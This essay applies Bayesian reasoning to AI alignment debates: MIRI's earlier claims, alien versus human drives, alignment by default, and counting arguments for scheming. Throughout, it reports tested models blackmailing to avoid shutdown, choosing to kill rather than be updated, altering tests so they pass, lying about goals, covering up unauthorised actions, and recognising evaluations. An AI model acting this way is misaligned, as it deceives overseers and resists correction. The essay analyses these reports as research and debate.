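The same evidence lowers the total from 79% to 58% for someone who started with a 30% probability that caring is hard. MIRI's researchers were much closer to the first case. Soares has long said that the "lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful AI system at anything at all, and in the discussion with Barnett he estimated that choosing what to point it at was less than 20% of the problem. Barnett could therefore be right about the texts, and the evidence would still have little effect on the estimates of the people who wrote them.

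Scoring MIRI's record is a separate exercise that weights each reading by the probability that MIRI meant it. Someone who gives the specification reading 80% and the "powerful systems only" reading 20% gets a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, and a factor of 2.3 against MIRI. With weights of 10% and 90%, the factor is about 1.1. On these numbers, the dispute over what the old essays meant changes the score by a factor of about two. Barnett said that MIRI's present arguments matter far more than whether it was wrong ten years ago. Another commenter thought the record was important because people should pay less attention to a group whose arguments have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction.

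### Reading old texts after the result

The texts show that MIRI described specification as difficult and that, well before GPT-4, it distinguished understanding from caring, but they don't contain the percentages in the table. Soares's phrase "no easy task" is consistent with giving a system like GPT-4 either a 5% or a 50% chance of doing what it did.

Published work may also not fully reflect what its authors believed. In a 2019 blog post, the AI researchers Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov discussed a household robot that might break things while cleaning because nobody had told it not to. Barnett later cited the post as typical of how alignment researchers saw the problem at the time. Shah replied that his picture of the problem when he started out in 2017 was "clearly wrong", and that by mid-2019 he was probably less worried about this kind of failure. He advised against reading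 too much into papers and posts written for machine learning researchers, since reviewers tended to object if authors gave their real motives. He also warned that his account of his own views was tidier than the reality.

Hindsight can distort the reading in either direction. A caring reading limited to powerful systems is the only one in the table under which GPT-4 does not count against MIRI, and MIRI's researchers say they always had this reading in mind. Yudkowsky says that nobody expected GPT-4, so nobody phrased the old essays to prevent a misunderstanding that only GPT-4 made tempting. He says that if someone had asked, he would have answered that a superintelligence would of course predict human writing well. This is believable, and the 2017 agenda supports it for superintelligence. But nobody asked him how well a much weaker system would do, and he would now be answering that question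 after seeing the result. Bensinger admitted that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of *inner alignment*, which means getting a system to pursue the goal that its training aims at.

Barnett also knew the result when he chose his reading. He could not find a concise definition of the value identification problem in MIRI's writings, so he wrote his own, which requires judgements that match those of ordinary people fairly accurately. GPT-4 comes close to meeting it, at least in text. Someone writing a definition in 2017, without knowing what language models would be good at, might have asked for a function that also works on video or that a determined opponent can't fool. Turner likewise worked out what the fragility claim implied for GPT-4 after GPT-4 had proved helpful.

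Relying on memory does not solve this problem. One reviewer of Barnett's post argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 knows their contents better than someone who read them in 2008 and relies on memory, and that this may also be true of Yudkowsky himself. Researchers could reduce hindsight on the critics' side by giving the old texts to readers who know nothing about language models and asking them what a system trained on human writing would do. However, few people who know the subject still meet that condition, and their answers would be their own probabilities, which may differ from the authors'.

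Numerical forecasts recorded at the time are much easier to score. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also answered Barnett, said that by 2017 he had expected training on human feedback to work well with language models, though his public writing did not make this clear. His forecasts from 2018 included a 7.5% chance that, by 2028, training on short tasks with human feedback or similar signals would produce AI that transforms the world. This let him check his memory against a figure, and he concluded that he had overestimated how much developers would rely on training models over long tasks. MIRI's essays contain no comparable figure for what a system like GPT-4 would do.

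### Models after GPT-4

Barnett predicted in 2023 that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. When he reviewed his post a year later, he still thought that language models usually carry out what users mean. Models much stronger than GPT-4 now also answer ethical questions sensibly and follow ordinary requests. This adds to the evidence against the understanding reading for systems short of superintelligence, and against the specification reading at an ordinary person's level. It does little to test Soares's stricter standard.

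The evidence on caring is more mixed. The 2025 cases of blackmail and cheating that Yudkowsky and Soares cite belong in the middle column of the table if the models involved knew what their developers wanted. A few such cases in staged tests do not put a model as a whole in that column, but they are the kind of failure we would expect under the caring reading but not under the broom story. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later essay by a researcher who still expects serious difficulty, describes "misaligned personas", in which a model takes on a character with bad aims, as the main inner alignment problem that developers have met in practice.

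The same essay also discusses the fear among some researchers that a model trained purely to predict text would turn into an agent with goals of its own. The author used to put the risk from this at 5–10% and now puts it at 1–5%, because models have remained predictors through a great deal of scaling. Using the midpoints, the fall from 7.5% to 3% corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.6 against the worry. One critic of the essay thinks the evidence deserves a larger update, since older arguments led people to expect ruthless optimisers and today's systems look much more like people.

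## Scoring "alien drives", "human drives" and alignment by default on the same evidence

The question of whether today's systems resemble people also divides Yudkowsky and Soares from Barnett and colleagues over the 2025 cases of blackmail and cheating. Both sides discuss the same cases, so we can score their claims on them. We should also score the claim that alignment happens by default on these cases.

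### Six cases and two explanations

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by language models. They say the list looks just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts and unlike what one would expect if AI were easy to make nice.

The first case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. When Apollo Research, an outside testing group, gave an early version instructions that invited scheming, the model lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the final version, but believed it behaved roughly like other models on the market. The final version rarely took extreme actions such as blackmail, though it did so more often than earlier models.

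In the second case, Anthropic tested models from several companies in an invented scenario, and nine out of ten chose to kill a person rather than undergo an update. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the models may only have been role-playing. In the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks by returning the answers the tests expected or altering the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares say it did this "regularly", whereas Anthropic had written "occasionally".

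The other three cases come from ordinary use. The chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". An update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Several chatbots reinforced their users' delusions, and some of those users became psychotic or attempted suicide.

Barnett and colleagues call all six behaviours "distinctly human, not alien". They point out that Hitler was a real person, and conclude that a "human drives" theory fits every item better. They add that most chatbots are not antisemitic, just as most people are not.

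Yudkowsky and Soares put the most weight on the delusions. A chatbot will say that encouraging a psychotic person is harmful, and then encourage one six hours into a conversation. They suggest that it may lose access to what it knows during a long conversation, or that it may be pursuing user satisfaction or an upbeat tone, but admit they are speculating. People also do things they call wrong, so the mismatch does not favour alien drives over human ones. It is evidence against the view that a system will behave well if it knows what good behaviour is.

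### How the rival and the description change the score

Suppose testers tell a model that they are about to shut it down and leave it a way to stop them. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| What the model does | Alien drives | Human drives | Nice AI is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the shutdown | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Does harm in a familiar way, such as blackmail | 30% | 48% | 4% |
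| Does harm for no reason that people recognise | 20% | 2% | 1% |

If the model resorts to blackmail, the result favours alien drives over "nice AI is easy" by 7.5 to 1 and human drives over alien drives by 1.6 to 1. So Yudkowsky and Soares can be right about the first comparison, and Barnett and colleagues about the second.

The result also depends on how specifically we describe the evidence. If we record only that the model did something harmful, the probability of the event is 50% under alien drives, 50% under human drives and 5% under alignment by default. The evidence then favors alien drives over alignment by default by 10 to 1, but doesn't favor either alien or human drives over the other. The vaguer description omits the detail that separated those two, so the more specific one is better whenever the detail is known.

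However, "a model imitating a blackmailer" explains the event as well as describing it, and so does "blackmail" if the word implies that the model wanted something for itself. The testers have only a transcript, and imitation is one more hypothesis about what produced it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested that hypothesis in *Teaching Claude Why*. In their example of a blackmail scenario, the model's main goal is to serve American interests, and it learns that the man who is about to wipe it is having an affair. They think Claude treated such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as AI characters in fiction do. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Training a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although none of the stories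 was written to target blackmail. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic traced the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

It is unclear which side this helps. People wrote the stories, but people who read a lot of science fiction do not usually blackmail colleagues because of it. Yudkowsky and Soares can also fit imitation into their theory. In *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they guess that a trick prompt makes the AI switch characters while its drive to play a character persists. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they write that the critical question is what drives the machinery that picks the mask.

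If, as in that answer, the alien part only chooses the mask, and the masks come from human writing, then alien drives should produce familiar misbehaviour about as often as human drives do. The first two columns become nearly the same, so the six cases no longer favour either theory. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that it made sense, in mid-2025, to speak of current models' preferences, which they think run on a "giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms". Such a tangle may well have produced the six cases, but then they are weak evidence about what a model wants.

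Their supplement contains better evidence for alienness than the six cases. Two copies of Claude Opus 3, left to talk to each other, drift into strange gibberish. GPT-5 writes prose full of tortured metaphors that other models rate highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling *Minecraft* players into a small box to protect them from threats. Observations like these belong nearer to the bottom row, which favours alien drives over human ones by 10 to 1. Barnett and colleagues discuss only the related case of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, and reply that nobody should expect a superintelligence's surroundings to select its inputs so adversarially. That reply doesn't explain why two models produce gibberish together. But a system could write strangely and still have ordinary aims, so odd prose is weak evidence about drives.

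Even if the evidence clearly favored human drives, that would not show that advanced AI is safe. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. But a commenter on their essay called alienness a red herring, since a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also cause a disaster. Suppose a reader starts with equal confidence in the three theories and puts the chance of disaster at 90% under alien drives, 50% under human drives and 10% if nice AI is easy. After updating on the blackmail evidence, the reader has 59% confidence in human drives and 37% in alien drives. The overall chance of disaster has still risen from 50% to 63%, because the safest theory, that nice AI is easy, lost the most confidence.

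### What defenders of alignment by default claim

"Nice AI is easy" is the opponents' phrase, and its 95% in the table may be stricter than its supporters would accept. *Alignment will happen by default*, a post written when GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's current model, is one of the fullest recent defences of the view. It describes today's systems as "really nice and somewhat naive". The classic argument had led its author to expect a lot of cheating from heavy optimisation, but the post says models cheat less than that and admit it when asked. It adds that they cannot yet hide their plans in their written reasoning, and that nobody has seen them plan a takeover there.

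The author reinterprets some well-known failures too. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade after its colleagues hinted at a coming merger and said they were counting on it. The author thinks the model guessed, reasonably, that its managers wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. The rate of such behaviour fell to almost 0% when the instructions strongly forbade it and rose to almost 100% when they strongly encouraged it. The same transcript can therefore be evidence of a model deceiving people under pressure or of one doing what it thinks its managers want.

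Commenters then had the same argument about lying. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document, and it invented some, then invented more when he insisted on real ones. He thought the model had optimised its answers to look good to him. Another replied that a model inventing a weather report will produce something that looks like one, so the convenient form of the quotations was no evidence of intent. The author called the invented quotations a reliability problem and "a bit of an update".

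Other defenders make weaker or different claims. Barnett and colleagues say language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what an average person would, though the choice would be close. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's summer 2025 models would contribute to a later catastrophe.

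Three readings of alignment by default cover most of this:

- Misconduct is rare on average.
- Models have no persistent hidden aims.
- Good behaviour lasts as capability rises.

Hubinger comes close to the first and doubts the third, so nobody should score them as one claim.

The first reading would lose support if a random sample of a model's work contained more misconduct than its supporters allow. They have to say what kind of work they mean, because measured rates vary widely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, says monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. But when testers wrote the start of a response for it, the model did something destructive in 18–25% of cases. A commenter on *alignment will happen by default* cited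 a 35% cheating rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on impossible coding tasks, even when the instructions asked it to report the problem instead.

Finding one model that pursued the same concealed goal in unrelated settings would be strong evidence against the second reading. A harmful act in a single scenario is much weaker evidence, especially when the instructions supplied the goal, as in the blackmail example. Not having found such a model supports the second reading, but how strongly depends on how easily people would notice one. If a model with a hidden aim had an 80% chance of revealing it in its written reasoning, seeing no sign of one there would be evidence against a hidden aim by 5 to 1. If the chance were 30%, the ratio would be only 1.4 to 1.

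That chance may be falling. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The argument from honest reasoning was therefore stronger when *alignment will happen by default* made it than it is now.

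Kutasov and colleagues found that trained models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This might mean that the models haven't fully adopted the Claude character, or that they have learned facts about Claude without connecting them to themselves.

The alignment-by-default reading would lose support if stronger models behaved worse under the same tests and with the same safety effort. Whether this has happened depends on what "default" includes. Anthropic reported in its shorter announcement, *Teaching Claude why*, that Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had done so. In between, the company had noticed the problem and changed its training. Opus 4 counts against the reading if "default" means the methods already in use, but the later models count for it if "default"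 means whatever developers normally do, including repairs.

### One incident and a rate

The first confirmed case of serious misconduct refutes the claim that models never commit it, but may support the claim that misconduct is rare.

Suppose a company checks 100,000 agent sessions and finds one serious incident. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the probability of finding exactly one would be about 37%. If it were one in 10,000, the company should have found about ten, and the probability of finding exactly one would be about 0.05%. The result therefore refutes the claim that such incidents never happen, and favours the lower rate over the higher one by about 800 to 1. The evidence for the lower rate comes entirely from the 99,999 uneventful sessions, which a news story about the incident may not mention.

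ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its agents in September. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports four more disclosed in October. The company rated two of these as critical and did not discover or disclose them until months later. The cases are strong evidence against the view that such behaviour does not happen. Without the number of sessions, they are weak evidence about its rate, and the delay suggests that other incidents may still be unknown.

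Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, which gives at least part of the denominator for estimating how often this happens. Even if ten of those runs had involved unauthorised access, the rate would have been below one in 14,000.

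Here too, how the incident is described affects the score. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the test environment was connected to the internet. One could say that the models broke into real systems, or that they did a hacking exercise that the organisers had failed to isolate from the internet. The incident is evidence about the models if they noticed that the systems were real and carried on, but it is mostly evidence about the organisers if the models had no way to tell that the systems were real.

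Some other cases are harder to attribute to the model's surroundings. Lindsey mentions attempts by Claude and other systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In a follow-up to the blackmail study, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Anthropic offers these cases as concrete examples of otherwise abstract threats and does not use them to estimate a rate. A cover-up shows that a model can conceal something, but it would count strongly against the "no persistent hidden aims" reading only if the concealment served the same aim across separate tasks.

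### Evidence that people went looking for

Many of the worst failures come from tests designed to produce them. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say there are many Claude examples because only Anthropic sets up the relevant tests. If so, a count of published failures is better evidence of how hard each company looks than of how its models compare.

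If a model fails each scenario with probability p, the chance that it fails at least one of N scenarios is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose a well-behaved model fails 2% of extreme scenarios and a badly behaved one fails 20%. If a tester writes one scenario in advance and the model fails it, the result favours the model being badly behaved by 10 to 1. If the testers try 50 scenarios and announce only that the model failed at least one, the factor drops to about 1.6, because a well-behaved model would fail at least one 64% of the time and a badly behaved one nearly always. If they publish the full record and it shows one failure in 50, the result favours the model being well behaved by about 2,000 to 1. The evidence is weaker in the second case because the testers left out the other results, so running many scenarios does no harm if they publish everything.

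The discount also depends on the claim. One genuine example is enough to show that blackmail is possible, however many scenarios it took to find, but showing that the example is typical of the model requires the results from every scenario tried. Disputes over contrived tests often arise because researchers are claiming that a behavior is possible and critics are asking whether it is typical.

Good results also need discounting, because a model may recognise the test. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison, says that the model openly showed awareness of being tested in all three scenarios of the blackmail suite. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies. According to the speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on misalignment tests for a similar reason. Both models had also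 trained on scenarios much like the tests. Their good results are therefore weak evidence, as they would be under the test-aware reading of the sentence about mature AI.

The same caution applies to outside checks. One participant in a discussion titled *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment*, about Claude Opus 4.6, argued that many of the most alarming failures need setups that hardly resemble normal use. That supports the first reading of alignment by default. A clean result in such setups is still informative, because the model has passed a harder test, provided that it did not realize it was being tested.

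### Training that carries over and training that does not

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail and which kinds of training would prevent it in situations the training had not covered. They concluded that their safety training had been enough for chatbots but not for agents, because it consisted mostly of conversations and included no examples of a model using tools. Here, good behaviour did not last when models gained a new ability, although the developers later fixed the problem.

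Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI refused temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In the best training set, a user rather than the AI faced a dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This set was 28 times smaller than the largest set of temptations, but it worked as well on the tests and better on a separate, broader audit.

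In another experiment, a base model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The benefit of such documents persisted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The models in these experiments predate Anthropic's publication of the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned about it beforehand.

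Barnett and colleagues compare training an AI to raising a person in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the person reliably comes to condemn it too. "You do get what you train for", they write. Their words are compatible with two versions of this idea. The fall from 22% to 15% fits poorly with the simplest version, in which a model copies the conduct it sees. The later results fit a version in which a model learns from reasons and descriptions of character.

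OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar experiment with a different result. Researchers trained a model on documents about either misaligned or aligned AIs before its final training. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in settings close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, the two kinds of document led to about the same scores. This is evidence against relying on such documents to instil good behaviour, and it slightly weakens the worry that sinister stories in the training data will do lasting harm.

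In December 2026, Lindsey thought that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues describe methods that they found surprisingly effective, which is consistent with Lindsey's view. If a laboratory tries many methods and publishes the best ones, its evidence is also the result of a search.

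The number of failed attempts can determine which hypothesis a record favours, and the word "often" is too vague to convey that number. Suppose each new method has a 20% chance of carrying over to new situations if alignment is brittle, and a 60% chance if alignment generalises well. Three successes in ten attempts would then favour brittleness by nearly 5 to 1, while five in ten would favour good generalisation by about 8 to 1.

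Held-out tests help with part of this problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. Anthropic cautioned that such tests are only proxies for real misalignment and that nobody had checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

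### The claims against the evidence

The table compares each claim with its denial. "For" and "against" mean that the wording of the claim determines the direction of the update but not its size. "Open" means that sensible readings of the claim give different directions or that some give no update. A dash means that the evidence hardly bears on the claim.

| Claim | Staged blackmail | Gibberish between models | Low rates in monitoring | Ethical training that carries over | Character training that stays narrow | Agents' misconduct, no total given |
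|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct can happen | For | – | – | – | – | For |
| Alien drives | Open | For | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Human drives | Open | Against | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Misconduct is rare | Open | – | For | Open | Open | Open |
| No persistent hidden aims | Open | – | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Good behaviour lasts | Open | – | Open | For | Against | Open |

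The last row has two settled entries because stronger systems will meet situations their training did not cover. The claim is therefore more likely if training carries over to new situations and less likely if it stays narrow. Both updates should be modest because neither result involved a large rise in capability.

Low rates in monitoring leave alien drives open because Yudkowsky and Soares never say how often such drives should show.

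The supplement supports two readings of alien drives, and the two training results score differently under each. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that the drives correlate with friendliness "in brittle ways". If brittleness is part of the theory, Lindsey's observation counts for the theory and the success of ethical advice counts against it. They also write that "nice surface behavior" is all that modern methods can really train for. On that reading, better training produces nicer surface behavior in more situations, and neither result is much evidence either way. Either reading is defensible, but a supporter who applies the brittle reading to Lindsey and the surface reading to Kutasov and colleagues counts the bad result for the theory without counting the good one against it. A defender of alignment by default makes the same mistake by attributing the repaired models to "default" methods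 and Opus 4 to a gap in those methods.

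## Getting probabilities by counting possible goals

Anyone who scores the claim about alien drives has to supply a rate of misbehaviour. Another family of arguments seems not to require one, because it starts from something people can count. The reasoning is that an AI system could have any of an enormous number of goals, and far more of them are harmful than friendly, so it will probably end up with a harmful one.

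In 2008 Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds on which every human fits inside one tiny circle. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper about economic growth under advanced AI, appeals to an "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. On this principle, there is one way to specify an AI's goals correctly and many ways to get them wrong.

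### The argument premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument has three stated premises:

1. A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Training rules out only the goals that lead to bad results during training, which leaves a vast number.
3. Nearly all the remaining goals would be disastrous for people if a powerful system pursued them.

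To conclude that the system will probably have a disastrous goal, the argument needs a fourth premise, often left unstated, that the remaining goals are all about equally likely. A lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. If the organiser had rigged the draw, nobody could work out a ticket's chances by counting the losing tickets.

Write N_H and N_F for the numbers of harmful and friendly goals, and p_H and p_F for the average probability of a single goal of each kind. Then

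$$\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{friendly})} = \frac{N_H}{N_F} \times \frac{p_H}{p_F}$$

Counting gives the first fraction on the right, and the hidden premise sets the second to 1. Suppose there are 999 harmful goals for every friendly one. Under the hidden premise, the probability of a harmful goal is 99.9%. With the same count, if training makes the average friendly goal a thousand times likelier than the average harmful one, the odds are about even. If training makes it a million times likelier, the probability of a harmful goal is about 0.1%.

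Carlsmith has applied this kind of argument to *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training only because that helps it pursue other aims later. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes two versions from his report. On the strict version, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" schemers, so training will probably produce one, other things being equal. On the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more convincing, though he admits it is "not especially principled".

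### Bertrand's paradox

The hidden premise is an application of the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to all possible outcomes when nothing is known to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope argue that the rule's success with dice is no evidence for it, because people make dice to land evenly. They also point out that anyone can use the rule to give any event a 50% chance by listing the outcomes as "it happens" and "it doesn't".

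A puzzle from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand shows that careless lists are not the only source of the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle, so each side of the triangle is a chord. Each side is 1/2 from the centre, and a chord is longer than a side exactly when it is closer to the centre than that. What is the probability that a random chord is longer than a side?

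- **Two random points on the circle.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
- **A random point on a radius.** Pick any radius and a random point along it, then draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
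- **A random point inside the circle.** Draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something. We can see why they disagree by working out the probability that the chord passes within a distance x of the centre. It is

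$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin x, \qquad x, \qquad x^2$$

for the three methods in order. Putting x = 1/2 gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. An even spread over the area of the circle is an uneven spread over distance from the centre, so nobody can be indifferent about both at once. The puzzle disappears once someone explains how they draw the chord. Throwing darts at the circle to choose midpoints is one physical process, and spinning a pointer twice to choose endpoints is another.

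### What to count

Someone who knows nothing about a future AI system faces the same choice. They could spread probability evenly over at least four things.

| What gets equal probability | What this favours |
|---|---|
| Each goal on a list | Whichever kind of goal the list divides most finely |
| Each function, meaning a complete table of inputs and outputs | Functions that fit the training examples and give arbitrary answers elsewhere |
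| Each setting of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts | Functions that many different settings produce |
| Each program of a fixed length | Functions that need only a short program, because the remaining space can hold anything |

The share of possible goals that count as helpful depends on how the list divides them. The share is tiny if the list has one entry for helpfulness and one for every object an AI might want to pile up, but large if it has a thousand varieties of helpfulness and a single entry for "piling things up".

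The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying indifference only to the most basic variable, the one that explains the others. For the chord, that would be whatever the person drawing it picks first. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's proposal, but they suspect that many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it. If an AI system had a separate slot for its goal, and all its behaviour followed from the goal in that slot, the goal would be the basic variable and counting goals might make sense.

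Belrose and Pope expect training to produce a collection of habits that people may or may not find it useful to describe as a goal. Their example is a frog that snaps at both flies and small black dots, which in its surroundings are usually flies. Philosophers have argued over which of the two the frog is really after, and Belrose and Pope think there need be no precise answer as long as the frog eats. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* thought its central point was important but called this attempt to do without goals "terrible greedy reductionism". Belrose and Pope's view is easiest to accept for familiar situations. Where small black dots are no longer usually flies, the frog will still snap at one or the other, and the worry about AI is about situations of that kind.

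### The same count predicts that neural networks fail

The best-known objection to counting arguments is a parody by Belrose and Pope. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to give good answers on examples it has not seen, while a network that *overfits*, or memorises its training examples, can do almost anything on new ones. There are "more" networks that overfit, so by the logic of counting, training should nearly always produce one.

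Their worked case is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions from problems to answers is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The network trained on 992 problems. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions get all of those right, but only roughly one in 10^185,000,000 of them also gets more than half of the new problems right. Real networks trained this way still learn to generalise.

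Networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Some had parameters close to those found by ordinary training, which produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data. Wider networks can represent more bad functions, yet they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

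An even spread of probability over functions gives successful generalisation a probability of practically zero. Generalisation happens all the time, so the Bayes factor against that spread is about as large as one can be. But this evidence counts only against an even spread over functions, and a defender of the argument about goals can choose a different spread.

Several commenters replied this way. One pointed out that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so counting settings doesn't predict overfitting. Suppose a program has 20 binary digits. A simple rule that takes 5 digits to write down leaves 15 free, so 2^15, or 32,768, programs compute it. A complicated rule that takes 12 digits leaves 8 free, so 256 programs compute it. If one simple rule and 100 complicated ones fit the training data, the probability that training finds a complicated one is 99%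 if we count rules and 44% if we count programs.

The commenter who had objected to the reductionism then asked what counting still contributes. In a lottery, the count determines the odds because every ticket has the same chance. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000, most possible values for its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. Once people weight the possibilities by simplicity, the weights matter as much as the count. A defender answered that one multiplies the count by the weights, as the formula above does. The defender added that, according to the argument, every reasonable choice of weights puts most of the probability on goals that people would not want.

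### Why goals might differ from functions

Another commenter replied with a reason to treat goals differently. Among functions that fit the training data, a simple one is often the one developers wanted. Goals may not work like this because, as Bensinger argued, a capable system with an unrelated goal may behave well in training to serve that goal. Nearly every goal then fits the training data equally well, and choosing the simplest doesn't help because it would probably be absurd.

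The commenter accepted that this depends on the system being able to plan such a deception. If it can't, the counting argument provides "negligible evidence". He also conceded that deception takes extra computation, because the system must track both the truth and its cover story, and that this counts somewhat against schemers.

The critic replied with an experiment on much simpler agents. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Countless strange rules match the randomised levels and ignore coins elsewhere, but the agent didn't learn any of them. In the formula's terms, a small change in training greatly changed the relative probabilities of the goals without changing the number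 of possible goals. But the agent could not plan a deception, so the experiment doesn't test the case that worries the other side.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection doesn't justify a number that low, because refuting one argument for a hypothesis removes only that reason to believe it, and the remaining probability depends on all the others. One commenter rejected the 0.1% for this reason, though he agreed that the strict version of the counting argument rests on a bad prior. He thought developers might mistakenly train models on data that rewards scheming, a risk that doesn't depend on the counting argument.

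Before deep learning, many researchers expected networks with more parameters than training examples to overfit, and a standard 2006 textbook illustrates the danger with curves that pass through every data point and are wrong everywhere else. Another commenter argued that the later success of such networks, after people had worked out good techniques, doesn't show that the earlier expectation was unreasonable. Nobody yet has comparable techniques against scheming. This is a fair defence of the weak claim that one shouldn't assume a new problem will solve itself, but it doesn't support a probability near 100%.

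### Are friendly goals rare on any spread?

A May 2026 LessWrong post used Bertrand's paradox to attack counting arguments. Its author compared choosing what to count to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and friendly goals can likewise look rarer or more common depending on how one lays out the space of possible minds. The author thought many disagreements about alignment come from using different projections, although people argue as if they disagreed about the world.

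One commenter answered that this only moves the question to which space to use, and that in almost all the spaces over which one could spread probability, minds that value human happiness take up only a small share. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objections. The commenter then asked whether the author would give even odds that a superintelligence will spend its time building anime cat-girls, and argued that any sensible way of encoding goals as strings of digits makes that outcome absurdly unlikely unless the encoding is designed to favor it.

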